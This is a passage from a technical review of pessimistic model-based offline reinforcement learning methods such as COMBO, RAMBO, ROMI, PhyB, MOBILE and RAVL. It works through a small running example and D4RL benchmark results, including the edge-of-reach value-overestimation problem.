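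The test compared a conservative critic with no critic. A plan of a few steps needs some estimate of the return after its last step, so an ordinary critic might have helped too, and the test can't separate the benefit of pessimism from the benefit of having any such estimate. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is closer to COMBO. It trains a policy on rollouts from a transformer world model and uses a conservative loss on real and imagined transitions to stop the policy from exploiting false predictions.

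These two designs treat an action like Gap differently. A one-step planner scores the jump as its reward of 1 plus 0.9 times the value of the predicted landing. If the landing is a familiar state that really is worth 20, a conservative critic can leave that value almost unchanged, and the planner chooses the jump. COMBO penalizes the jump itself, which the dataset hardly contains.

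## What does an adversarially altered model protect against?

COMBO lowers values in the critic and leaves the model's predictions unchanged. *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) introduces robust adversarial model-based offline reinforcement learning (RAMBO), which trains the critic as usual but trains the dynamics model to predict bad outcomes for the current policy wherever the dataset allows them. Like COMBO, RAMBO needs no estimate of uncertainty.

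### A game between policy and model

RAMBO treats training as a game with two players. The policy tries to raise its expected return in the model, and the model tries to lower that return while still fitting the data. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, had already posed the problem and analysed it, but without an algorithm that could run on a robot task. Write $V^\pi_{\hat T}$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in model $\hat T$. The agent looks for

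$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\hat T\in\mathcal M}V^{\pi}_{\hat T},\qquad \mathcal M=\Big\{\hat T:\ \mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\mathrm{TV}\big(\hat T_{\mathrm{fit}}(s,a),\hat T(s,a)\big)^2\big]\le\xi\Big\}.$$

Here $\hat T_{\mathrm{fit}}$ is the model that ordinary training produces from the dataset $D$, TV is total variation, and $\xi$ sets how far a model may depart from $\hat T_{\mathrm{fit}}$. The average covers only recorded state-action pairs, so every model in the set must nearly agree with the fitted one on the data but may predict anything elsewhere. In RAMBO, $\hat T$ predicts the reward as well as the next state, so the adversary can lower both the predicted reward and the value of the predicted next state.

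Consider the five-action example with an unrestrained adversary, which picks the worst possible outcome for any action that the data don't settle.

| Action | Learned Q | Q after altering next states | Q after altering next states and rewards | True Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gap | 19 | 1 | −10 | 1 |
| Unlabelled | 15 | 6 | −10 | 3 |
| Mislabelled | 15 | 15 | 15 | 3 |
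| Edge | 28 | 28 | 28 | 5.5 |

The worst next state is worth 0, so Gap's value falls to its reward of 1 and Unlabelled's to its false reward of 6. If the adversary can also choose the reward, it picks −10 for both, removing the false 6. Mislabelled and Edge keep their learned values because the data fix their transitions and rewards, and the agent still chooses Edge.

The adversary works even when the ensemble agrees. If every network predicted the same safe landing for Gap, the data would still not rule out a fall, so the worst model in the set would predict one. The drawback, as with COMBO, is that this also lowers the value of an unrecorded jump that would reach the far side.

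Rigter (2022) explains in the doctoral thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that worst-case methods of this kind guard against missing knowledge but are neutral towards chance, because they take the expected return within each candidate model. In theory, they therefore don't penalize randomness whose odds are well recorded. For example, a die roll that appears often in the data keeps its average value, whereas MOPO would penalize it for its predicted spread.

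### Training the model to lower value

To play its side of the game, the model needs to know which change in its parameters $\phi$ would reduce the policy's return. Rigter and colleagues derive this model gradient in the same way as the standard gradient for training a policy:

$$\nabla_\phi V=\mathbb E\Big[\big(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_\phi\log\hat T_\phi(s',r\mid s,a)\Big].$$

The expectation is over steps that the current policy takes inside the current model. The bracket is the difference between the value of one predicted outcome and the average value for the same action. Suppose the model gives Gap an equal chance of reaching the far side, worth 20, and of falling, worth 0. The average is $1+0.9\times10=10$. Reaching the far side yields 19, which is 9 above average, and falling yields 1, which is 9 below. A step down the gradient therefore shifts probability from reaching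 the far side to falling.

On its own, this would push the model towards disaster everywhere. The full loss adds the usual term for fitting the data:

$$\mathcal L_\phi=\lambda V^{\pi}_\phi-\mathbb E_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\big[\log\hat T_\phi(s',r\mid s,a)\big].$$

The adversarial weight $\lambda$ is unrelated to the $\lambda$ in MOPO's penalty. When the adversarial weight is small, any change to the model that makes a recorded outcome less likely worsens the second term more than it improves the first. Away from the data, only the first term directly affects the model.

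Training begins with an ordinary fit of the ensemble, as in MOPO. The agent then repeats three steps 2,000 times:

1. Generate rollouts of two or five steps from recorded states, using the current model.
2. Update the critic and policy 1,000 times with soft actor-critic, on batches that are half recorded and half imagined.
3. Update the model 1,000 times. Each update uses 256 recorded transitions for the fit and 256 newly imagined ones for the model gradient, which is valid only for steps from the current policy and model.

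Rigter and colleagues illustrate the effect on a problem whose state is a single number, where higher states give higher rewards and the dataset contains only actions between −0.3 and 0.3. An ordinary model extends the upward trend in the data, and the agent picks an action near 1. After 15 rounds of adversarial training, the model still matches the recorded transitions but predicts low states for actions outside that range, and the agent picks about 0.3, the best action in the data.

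### The coverage guarantee

Uehara and Sun's guarantee compares the learned policy with any other policy $\pi^*$, and the argument has the same shape as MOPO's. Suppose the true dynamics belong to the set $\mathcal M$, and let $T^\circ$ be the model in the set that is worst for $\pi^*$. Then

$$\eta(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\min_{\hat T\in\mathcal M}V^{\hat\pi}_{\hat T}\;\ge\;\min_{\hat T\in\mathcal M}V^{\pi^*}_{\hat T}\;=\;V^{\pi^*}_{T^\circ}.$$

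The first inequality holds because reality is one of the candidates, so a policy's value under the worst candidate can't exceed its value in reality. This lower bound on value, which Rigter and colleagues cite, holds for every policy. The second inequality holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest worst-case value.

What remains is the gap between $V^{\pi^*}_{T^\circ}$ and the true return $\eta(\pi^*)$. Both $T^\circ$ and the true dynamics are close to the fitted model on the data, so they are close to each other there. To carry this over to the states and actions that $\pi^*$ visits, the theorem uses a coverage coefficient $C_{\pi^*}$. It is the largest ratio, over all models in the class, between a model's average squared error on what $\pi^*$ visits in reality and its average squared error on the data. If $\pi^*$ never visits a pair more than four times as often as the data contain it, the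 coefficient is at most 4. With high probability,

$$\eta(\pi^*)-\eta(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{c_1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}\,\varepsilon_n},$$

where $c_1$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_n$ collects the terms for the richness of the model class, the width of the set and the amount of data.

The dataset therefore has to cover only the policy the agent is meant to match, whereas many earlier guarantees for model-free methods required data that cover every policy. Uehara and Sun's result holds even when $\pi^*$ bases its actions on the whole history, and for any class of models that contains the true model.

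Like the other bounds, this one is loose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, no shortfall can exceed 100, but the bound's leading factor is 10,000. Even with $c_1=1$ and a coverage coefficient of 4, the bound is below 100 only when $\varepsilon_n$ is below 0.000025.

The assumption that the set contains the true dynamics also fails on D4RL, where the total variation distance between the model and the simulator is always 1. The set therefore contains the true dynamics only if $\xi$ is at least 1, and a set that large contains every possible model.

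### From the theorem to the code

RAMBO's code doesn't solve the game in the theorem. It replaces total variation with the likelihood of the data, which is easier to compute, and no longer uses $\xi$. A method that enforced the limit would raise the penalty for departing from the data whenever the model strayed too far, and lower it afterwards. Rigter and colleagues instead keep $\lambda$ constant, because they found that this worked with little tuning. As a result, the procedure doesn't check whether the model is still in the set.

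The theorem also requires the worst model for each policy. Even with a thousand gradient steps per round, the adversary never finishes searching for that model before the policy changes again. The agent's value estimate is therefore not a lower bound in practice, and early in training it is too high for many actions that are not in the dataset.

The two players also share a critic. The policy uses it to learn which actions are good, and the model uses it to learn which outcomes are bad, so the quality of the adversary's attacks depends on the critic's value estimates. If the critic wrongly valued the bottom of the gap at 30 and the far side at 20, the adversary would predict a safe landing because the critic rated that as the worse outcome.

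Rigter and colleagues set the adversarial weight to 0.0003 or zero on every benchmark dataset. They report that larger weights can destabilize training and drive $Q$ to extremely negative values, while smaller ones change the model too slowly to matter. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, tested a range of weights on HalfCheetah medium-expert. Weights of 0, 0.0003 and 0.005 gave nearly the same $Q$-values. At 0.05 and 0.1 the values diverged downwards, and at 0.1 the adversarial gradient exploded. On this dataset, a weight that has an effect without causing collapse would have to lie between 0.005 and 0.05, above the standard setting of 0.0003.

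### How much the adversary adds

The main ablation tests whether so small a weight matters, but the comparison favours RAMBO. Over the twelve D4RL robot datasets, RAMBO's scores add up to 826.2 with adversarial updates and 694.4 without them. For the higher total, Rigter and colleagues ran three settings on each dataset and counted the best one. One of the three had a weight of zero, and it scored best on four datasets (HalfCheetah random and Walker2d random, medium and medium-replay). The lower total did not include a similar choice of weight.

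Their separate results for each setting allow a fairer comparison, with five-step rollouts throughout:

| Dataset | Weight 0.0003 | Weight 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 92.8 ± 6.0 | 47.5 ± 36.0 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 93.5 ± 10.3 | 36.7 ± 9.5 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 83.3 ± 9.1 | 77.6 ± 14.3 |
| Walker2d medium | 76.8 ± 4.8 | 86.9 ± 2.7 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 62.1 ± 33.5 | 85.0 ± 15.0 |
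| Walker2d medium-expert | 31.7 ± 49.8 | 50.8 ± 57.8 |

Across all twelve datasets, the agent scores a total of 740.1 with the adversary and 684.2 without it, so the difference shrinks from 132 points to 56. The agent scores 102 points more with the adversary on two Hopper datasets combined, but 46 points less on the other ten. The weight hardly matters on HalfCheetah, where no dataset's score changes by more than about 4 points. This fits what Qiao and colleagues saw in the $Q$-values there. The gains on the two Hopper datasets are too large to be luck, but they don't show that adversarial training helps in general.

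Rigter and colleagues also tried choosing among the three settings without the simulator. They added the average $Q$ at the end of training to its variance over the last 100 rounds and took the setting with the lowest sum, reasoning that values should be low and stable. Fresh runs with the chosen settings totalled 785.5, about 41 points less than when the simulator was used to choose. That is a modest loss for a procedure that someone with only a dataset could follow.

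### Pessimism that arrives late

Leaving the search for the worst model unfinished may have an advantage. Rigter and colleagues compared RAMBO with COMBO on a toy problem in which the agent takes one action between −1 and 1 and receives a reward equal to the state it reaches. The data cover four narrow bands of actions, whose average rewards are 1, 0.5, 1.25 and 1.5. All actions well away from these bands give a reward of 0.5. Over 20 runs, RAMBO averaged 1.49 and COMBO 1.41, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005).

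COMBO lowers the value of unrecorded actions from the start, so each band becomes a separate peak in the learned $Q$. A policy that improves in small steps can get stuck at the peak at 1.25, because every small change in its action lowers $Q$. RAMBO's values for the actions between the bands start too high and fall only as adversarial training alters the model. Before they fall, the policy can move through those actions to the best band.

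The scores fit this explanation closely. If every run ended in the band worth 1.5 or the one worth 1.25, one run in 20 stuck in the lower-scoring band would give the reported average of 1.49 and standard deviation of 0.05, and seven would give the reported 1.41 and 0.12. COMBO also used the best of five values of $\beta$, including some lower than those in its original experiments.

The problem lasts a single step and has one action dimension, though, so it provides little evidence of how often robots get stuck in this way. RAMBO also used an adversarial weight of 0.03 here, a hundred times its benchmark setting. Rigter and colleagues suggest that other methods could also raise their penalties gradually, and note that the delay may lengthen training.

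### Keeping the adversary under control

Later work has mostly tried to replace the fragile weight. Qiao and colleagues attribute the problem to the model gradient, which pushes the model toward places where value drops sharply. Their method, ROMI, gives the model a bounded target instead. For each recorded transition, it samples states within a distance $\xi$ of the recorded next state, finds the lowest value among them, and trains the model to predict a next state with about that value.

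A model trained only to match values could predict states far from the real ones, so ROMI also trains it on the likelihood of the data, with a learned weight for each transition. ROMI adjusts these weights to bring the resulting model close to the pessimistic targets. When Qiao and colleagues varied $\xi$ from 0.01 to 10 on HalfCheetah medium-expert, larger values lowered $Q$ as intended, and training never collapsed. ROMI also outscored RAMBO on eleven of twelve D4RL datasets.

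Qiao and colleagues treat finding the worst model within an average distance $\xi$ as equivalent to finding the worst state within $\xi$ of each outcome. This equivalence is not exact, because an adversary limited only in average distance could leave most outcomes unchanged and move a few much further than $\xi$, perhaps into a dangerous state.

ROMI's larger weakness is that its targets exist only for transitions in the dataset, so nothing directly lowers Gap, which is unrecorded. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the network generalizing its pessimism from recorded actions to unrecorded ones. RAMBO's adversary, by contrast, attacks whatever actions the policy currently takes, including Gap.

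Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, object to the alternating updates. In RAMBO each player treats the other as a fixed part of the environment. The policy moves towards Gap because the current model promises a landing, the model then removes the landing, and the policy has to move back. Their method, ROMBRL, makes the policy a leader that anticipates the model's reply. Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters, $J$ its return in the model and $\mathcal L$ the model's loss. The basic form of the policy's update direction is

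$$\nabla_\theta J-\big(\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}\mathcal L\big)^{\top}\big(\nabla^2_{\phi}\mathcal L\big)^{-1}\nabla_\phi J.$$

The first term is the usual one. The second estimates how the worst model would shift if the policy changed, and how much that shift would reduce the return.

ROMBRL also learns the penalty for leaving the set of plausible models, raising it when the model departs too far from the data. The policy update accounts for how this penalty will change, as well as how the model will. In a test on Walker2d medium, alternating updates gave the lowest return. Accounting for the model's response with a fixed penalty helped only slightly, and most of the gain came from including the learned penalty. Another change addresses old rollouts, which came from earlier versions of the model and no longer match the current one.

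To test whether policies withstand disturbances, Chen and colleagues added 5 percent random noise to every state transition at test time. Across nine D4RL datasets, ROMBRL averaged 92.8 without noise and 93.4 with it, while RAMBO fell from 82.7 to 66.0. RAMBO's noiseless scores come from a public code library rather than from the same runs, so some of its drop may have other causes. Still, such a large drop under slight noise means that RAMBO, a worst-case method, probably did not find the worst case.

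*ARMOR* changes the quantity that the adversary attacks. According to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, the adversary lowers the difference between the policy's value and that of a reference policy. A change to the model that lowers both values equally therefore does not help the adversary.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, reverse the roles by making the policy the adversary. The policy searches for behaviour whose return in the model differs most from its real return, and the model is trained to close that gap. This makes the model more accurate rather than more pessimistic. In their control experiments, it cut prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. But their method also involves choosing where to gather new data,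 which an offline agent can't do.

### Penalties as softened worst cases

Worst-case methods that use a set of plausible models treat the unlikely models the same as the likely ones. Rigter's thesis identifies this as a shortcoming, since these methods may sacrifice performance in most cases to improve it in a very improbable one. One remedy is to let the adversary choose any model but penalize it for implausible choices. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* shows that this results in an uncertainty penalty again.

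Let $P$ be a reference distribution over next states. The adversary picks another distribution $m$ and pays $\alpha$ for each unit of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, a measure of how improbable $m$ would look if $P$ were correct. A standard identity gives the result:

$$\min_m\Big\{\mathbb E_m[V]+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,P)\Big\}=-\alpha\log\mathbb E_P\big[e^{-V/\alpha}\big]\approx\mathbb E_P[V]-\frac{1}{2\alpha}\mathrm{Var}_P[V].$$

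The agent gets the ordinary expected value minus a penalty on its variance. A high $\alpha$ discourages attacks and makes the penalty small. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the exact expression approaches the worst case.

Suppose five models give Gap's landing values of 40, 40, 20, 0 and 0, as in the MC-ETM example, and treat each model as equally likely. The average is 20 and the variance is 320.

| Charge α | Softened worst case | Average minus variance penalty |
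|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| 20 | 12.8 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | −12.0 |

The variance formula and the adversary's worst case agree while the penalty is small. At $\alpha=5$ the formula gives −12, which is lower than any of the five models predicts, so an adversary choosing among them could not produce it. A large penalty is therefore more pessimistic than the worst case it approximates.

Penalties used in practice also match the derivation less closely than the algebra suggests. The derivation takes the true dynamics as its reference, so its variance is randomness in the environment. Practical methods substitute an ensemble, whose pooled variance includes both this randomness and disagreement from missing data. The formula concerns variance in value, while MOPO measures spread in the predicted state and reward. Fang and colleagues' penalty comes closer because it measures disagreement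 about value.

The identity also gives the adversary's best choice, which is to multiply the probability of each outcome by $e^{-V/\alpha}$ and rescale. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* builds a method, PhyB, around weights of this form. PhyB changes how much the agent believes each model but leaves the models unchanged. For each state and action, it draws $N$ models from a larger pool, keeps the $k$ that predict the lowest next value, and averages those with exponential weights that favour the lowest.

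With the five values above and a temperature of 20 in place of $\alpha$, Gap is worth 1 at $k=1$, 3.8 at $k=3$ and 7.2 at $k=5$, compared with 19 under a plain average. Setting $k=1$ uses the single worst model at each step. The paper proves that the value never falls as $k$ grows, and that drawing more models for the same $k$ never raises the value on average. A designer can therefore adjust the pessimism smoothly, without the collapse that limits RAMBO's weight.

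The paper calls PhyB's estimate a strict lower bound on the true return if the ensemble contains the true dynamics. But even then, its theorem allows the estimate to exceed the true return by up to the temperature times $\gamma\ln k/(1-\gamma)$. This term is zero only when $k=1$. In the example with $k=3$, it is 198, while the largest possible error is 200.

The condition is hard to meet because a finite set of trained networks is unlikely to include a robot's exact dynamics. If all five models predicted the same false landing, Gap would keep its 19, as it does under LEQ.

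## Why might the value head need its own penalty?

In the five-action example, the model predicts Edge's reward and next state correctly, so a penalty on the model's errors would not lower Edge's value. The error is in the value head, which values that next state at 30 when it is worth 5. Sims and colleagues argue that such errors do more damage on the standard benchmarks than model errors do. Their main evidence is an experiment with an error-free model.

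### Perfect dynamics, failing agents

Sims and colleagues ran the usual training loop with the true dynamics in place of the learned model, so every imagined next state and reward was correct. Rollouts still started from recorded states and stopped after a few steps.

Methods that penalize uncertain dynamics have nothing to penalize on this loop, so the penalties of MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE all become zero and the three methods become the same unpenalized agent. *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MOBILE, which is the most recent of the three and had the best D4RL scores. In theory the unpenalized agent should do very well, since Yu and colleagues derive from their theorem that an agent with perfect dynamics and zero uncertainty recovers the optimal policy.

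| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | Same agent, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 ± 1.2 | 72.2 ± 4.1 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 71.7 ± 1.2 | 72.2 ± 4.1 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 ± 2.5 | 84.9 ± 17.6 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 ± 0.6 | 17.2 ± 11.1 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 103.9 ± 1.0 | 71.5 ± 32.2 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 ± 0.2 | 6.1 ± 6.8 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 ± 1.1 | 7.2 ± 1.6 |
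| Walker2d medium-replay | 89.9 ± 1.5 | 7.9 ± 1.9 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 ± 0.7 | 7.7 ± 2.1 |

The average falls from 96.7 to 38.5, and on five of the nine datasets the agent ends up below 20. HalfCheetah gets off lightly. (Its first two entries under true dynamics are identical, down to the standard deviation, so one may be a copying error.)

The collapse also occurs when the model is only nearly perfect. On Walker2d medium-expert, Sims and colleagues blended the learned model's predictions with the true ones in varying proportions. MOPO failed as the blend approached the true predictions, even though they retuned its penalty over values from 1 to 200.

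They conclude that every existing method with a dynamics penalty would fail under true dynamics. That follows for methods that use short rollouts and a critic. It is less clear for MOReL as Kidambi and colleagues built it, because its rollouts run for 400 or 500 steps. The test also doesn't cover COMBO, whose penalty stays in place when the model is perfect. Someone with a perfect model would also run longer rollouts. Designers keep rollouts short because learned models make errors, and the experiment shows that short rollouts cause a problem of their own.

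### Values that nothing trains

In a five-step rollout from a recorded state $s_0$ to a last state $s_5$, the agent stores five transitions. For each one, it moves $Q(s_t,a_t)$ towards $r_t+\gamma Q(s_{t+1},\pi(s_{t+1}))$. It therefore updates the critic at $s_0$ to $s_4$ using the critic's values at $s_1$ to $s_5$, so the value at $s_5$ is used in a target although the agent doesn't update the critic there.

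Usually another rollout passes through the same state earlier on, and the critic gets its training there. Some states never get that chance. Sims and colleagues call a state edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it at step $k$, the end of the rollout, but no policy can reach it sooner. With $\rho_{t,\pi}(s)$ as the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $t$, the definition for deterministic dynamics is

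$$\exists\,\pi:\ \rho_{k,\pi}(s)>0,\qquad\text{and}\qquad \rho_{t,\pi}(s)=0\ \text{ for all }\pi\text{ and all }t<k.$$

When the model is stochastic, a small threshold replaces zero. Which states qualify depends on the dynamics, the rollout length and the starting states.

The critic's value for a state the agent never acts from starts out arbitrary. If that value is too high, the policy learns to move toward the state, and more rollouts end there. More data does not correct the error, because none of it shows what return follows from that state. The error also spreads to earlier states, shrinking by only 1 percent per step at $\gamma=0.99$.

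For these errors to grow without bound, the critic must train on its own estimates. Suppose the network extrapolates so that its estimate for an untrained last state is always 5 percent above its estimate for the state before. Ignoring rewards, each backup then multiplies values by $0.99\times1.05$, or about 1.04, and a value of 100 passes $10^{10}$ after about 475 rounds. Any upward extrapolation of more than about 1 percent is enough to outweigh the discount and make values grow. At a state that does receive updates, the backup would pull the estimate back down.

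States in a real robot task are continuous, so the agent hardly ever visits the same one twice. The extent to which a last state counts as untrained therefore depends on how closely it resembles states the critic has trained on.

Imagined data solves the model-free problem of actions whose values are never trained, because the policy picks both the action whose value is updated and the action in the target. But the state in which the policy takes the target action can still be unfamiliar.

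### Testing the explanation

On Walker2d medium-expert with a learned model and no penalty, $Q$-values rose beyond $10^{10}$. If inflated rewards in the model were the cause, then at $\gamma=0.99$ the agent would have to collect about $10^{8}$ per step. Sims and colleagues looked at what agents collected during training:

| Dataset | Average reward per step in the model | Average true reward per step |
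|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 4.89 | 5.01 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 2.37 | 2.44 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 3.96 | 3.96 |

False transitions can't explain the explosion by themselves either. A model may predict the wrong next state, but that state still has a true value, and if no reward exceeds 10, no true value exceeds 1,000. The model could still be doing smaller damage, because an overestimate of a few hundred would ruin a policy but be too small to notice next to $10^{10}$.

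For a more direct test, Sims and colleagues built a small environment in which the state is a point in the plane and each action moves it. Starting points lie in a square, full episodes last 30 steps, and rollouts stop after 10, again with perfect dynamics. The points an agent can reach in 10 steps but no fewer form a band around the area it can reach sooner.

Performance improved for about 25 rounds of training. The policy then began to head for places it had not yet visited, where the value estimates had never been corrected. After about 160 rounds it reached the outer band, the value estimates grew without limit, and performance collapsed. The final policy headed for an arbitrary point in the band, regardless of the rewards.

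Sims and colleagues then repeated the run and inserted the correct values at edge-of-reach states only. The change affected 0.4 percent of the states over training but fully restored learning. This is strong, direct evidence that these states caused the failure in this environment. For the robots the evidence is indirect, because nobody can insert correct values without first solving the task.

### RAVL: the lowest of several critics

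The remedy is reach-aware value learning (RAVL). It has no dynamics penalty on the robot tasks. Instead it trains $N$ critics, and every one of them moves towards the same target:

$$Q_n(s,a)\;\leftarrow\; r+\gamma\min_{i=1,\dots,N}Q_i\big(s',\pi(s')\big).$$

The critics share a target, so they come to agree at states where they are trained. At other states, each critic's estimate depends on its starting weights and how it extrapolates, so the estimates spread out and the lowest is well below the average. In the small environment, the spread was much larger at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere, and RAVL did about as well as the agent with the correct values inserted. RAVL also uses a loss term from EDAC, a model-free method, to keep the critics from becoming too alike.

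Taking a minimum amounts to subtracting a multiple of the spread, and the multiple grows with the number of critics. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, the lowest of two lies on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of ten 1.54, and the lowest of thirty 2.04. Edge's next state has a mean estimate of 30 and a spread of 13:

| Critics | Lowest estimate, on average | Edge's Q |
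|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.7 | 21.4 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 30 | 3.4 | 4.1 |

SAC, the loop's standard algorithm, already uses two critics, but with two the agent still prefers Edge. With ten critics, Edge ties with Road. Subtracting exactly twice the spread gives a next value of $30-26=4$ and a $Q$ of 4.6, slightly below the true 5.5. The rule would also subtract 26 from a next state that really was worth 30 if the critics disagreed as much, since wide disagreement shows only that their estimates are unreliable.

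Sims and colleagues used ten critics on every robot dataset except Hopper medium-expert, which needed thirty. The cost is small, as even 100 critics add only about 1 percent to the running time. RAVL does not collapse when the model becomes perfect:

| Dataset | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 78.7 ± 2.0 | 76.4 ± 3.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 74.9 ± 2.0 | 77.3 ± 2.2 |
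| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 102.1 ± 8.0 | 109.3 ± 1.3 |
| Hopper medium | 90.6 ± 11.9 | 101.6 ± 0.9 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 103.1 ± 1.1 | 101.1 ± 0.5 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 110.1 ± 1.8 | 107.2 ± 0.9 |
| Walker2d medium | 86.3 ± 1.6 | 101.2 ± 2.3 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 83.0 ± 2.5 | 86.4 ± 3.0 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.5 ± 2.4 | 103.5 ± 1.2 |

With learned models, RAVL averages 93.8 on these datasets, close to MOBILE's 96.7. Tuning still matters somewhat. Sims and colleagues chose the rollout length, the share of real data and the strength of the diversity term separately for each dataset. They describe RAVL as stable across a hundredfold range of diversity strengths, but on HalfCheetah medium-replay the weakest setting scored 61.7 and the strongest 74.9, while on HalfCheetah medium the weakest scored higher than the strongest.

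EDAC, like RAVL, uses the lowest estimate from its critics, but it trains them on recorded data alone. Taking the lowest estimate then penalizes any action that the policy that produced the data would not have taken. RAVL trains its critics on the new policy's own actions, so the same rule penalizes only unfamiliar states and leaves the policy freer to depart from the data. RAVL's total score across the twelve D4RL robot datasets is 927, compared with 911 for EDAC. Most of the advantage comes from HalfCheetah medium and medium-replay, where RAVL leads by about 13 points each. It trails by 11 points on Hopper medium.

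### Does model error still matter?

If edge-of-reach states cause the trouble, we need another explanation for why dynamics penalties helped. Sims and colleagues think they helped by accident. Rollouts that end far from the data tend to end in states where both the model and the critic have high uncertainty, so penalizing uncertain dynamics also discourages the policy from moving toward edge-of-reach states. They measured the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the variance of RAVL's critics, and found 0.49 on Hopper medium-replay, 0.43 on Walker2d medium-expert and 0.27 on HalfCheetah medium. These moderate correlations make their explanation plausible but leave most of the variation in either quantity unexplained.

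Comparing the two columns for RAVL gives a better argument. Once the value head has its own protection, replacing the learned model with the true dynamics raises the average score only from 93.8 to 96.0, and part of that gain may come from retuning the diversity term. A dynamics penalty therefore had little room to improve the results on these nine datasets.

I doubt this carries over to harder problems, and Sims and colleagues are also cautious. They note that models for the main benchmarks are highly accurate, and they call dynamics error a separate problem that would need its own penalty elsewhere. In one such case, V-D4RL, a benchmark where the agent sees camera images instead of joint angles, they kept a penalty on model disagreement alongside the value ensemble because it improved performance.

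On AntMaze, a set of maze tasks for a four-legged robot, Park and Lee found false predictions that changed the agent's behaviour. In the medium-sized mazes, every learned model predicted that the robot could walk through some walls between nearby places, so the agent planned shortcuts that did not exist. Its success rate varied widely between training runs. On the Hopper and Walker2d tasks, their models sometimes failed to predict a fall, and high scores suddenly dropped to zero.

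Like earlier methods, their agents also had access to the task's true rule for when an episode ends. When Park and Lee made the agent learn that rule from data, errors in this one component of the model cut the sum of its success rates over eight mazes by about half, from 461.8 to 232.6. Model errors also affected the ANYmal robot, which earned high rewards in its model but could not walk under the real dynamics.

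The experiment with true dynamics shows that model error mattered little on a benchmark whose models are good, but it doesn't show whether model error matters where models are worse. It also shows that a dynamics penalty doesn't reliably protect the value head, because the penalty weakens as the model improves while the value head's problem remains.

A value penalty can't replace a dynamics penalty either. RAVL's critics train on the model's imagined steps, so if the model wrongly predicts that the jump across Gap succeeds, every critic learns from the same error. They all value Gap at 19, which leaves no spread to subtract. Once Edge falls to 4.6, Gap becomes the agent's first choice, and a dynamics penalty is needed to lower Gap's value too.

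### Disagreement between targets

MOBILE also measures disagreement in value, but across a different set of networks, the ensemble of dynamics models. Each model predicts a next state, the critic evaluates each prediction, and the penalty is the spread of the resulting targets $r+\gamma Q(s',\pi(s'))$. Sun and colleagues argue that the error in the target is what matters and that MOPO's measure bounds it only loosely. They report that their own measure comes much closer to this error.

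If five models again predict landings for Gap worth 40, 40, 20, 0 and 0, a penalty of one standard deviation lowers Gap's value from 19 to 2.9. MOBILE's penalty, like the one Fang and colleagues compute from their energy models, is zero when the predicted landings differ but are worth the same.

MOBILE's guarantee has the same form as MOPO's. The learned policy falls short of the best one by at most twice the penalty that the best policy accumulates. According to *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir, 2024), this guarantee requires the penalty to be at least as large as the error in the target at every state and action. The bound grows with the penalty, so a penalty that follows the target error closely gives a better guarantee than one that allows for the worst effect of a misplaced state. But the penalty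 must also cover the error at edge-of-reach states, which never receive a backup.

MOBILE's penalty vanishes under true dynamics even though it concerns value. At Edge, all the models predict the same correct next state and the critic gives it the same inflated 30, so the targets do not differ. Edge keeps its 28, and the penalty from Fang and colleagues would miss the inflation too.

MOBILE estimates the spread from ten sampled next states. Such a small sample makes the penalty noisy, and Akgül and colleagues argue that the noise slows learning. Their method, MOMBO, instead treats the predicted next state as a normal distribution and calculates, layer by layer, the mean and variance of the critic's output. This takes two passes through the critic rather than ten.

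MOMBO learned faster on a large set of benchmark tasks and ended at about the same level, so the noise seems to slow training more than it reduces final quality. Akgül and colleagues also prove a tighter bound for MOMBO than for sampling, but the sampling bound is too loose for that to matter much here. For HalfCheetah, with rewards up to 11.7, $\gamma=0.99$, 1,000-step episodes and ten samples, the largest possible shortfall is 1,170, but the sampling bound allows about 6 million at 95 percent confidence, even if the factor for the critic's weights is only 1.

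A designer could also train the model to reduce the difference between two estimates of a state's value, one from the recorded data and one from the model. This training focuses on making the model accurate where errors change decisions. It doesn't directly help at Gap, where there is no recorded outcome to compare.

### Pessimism through the critic's loss

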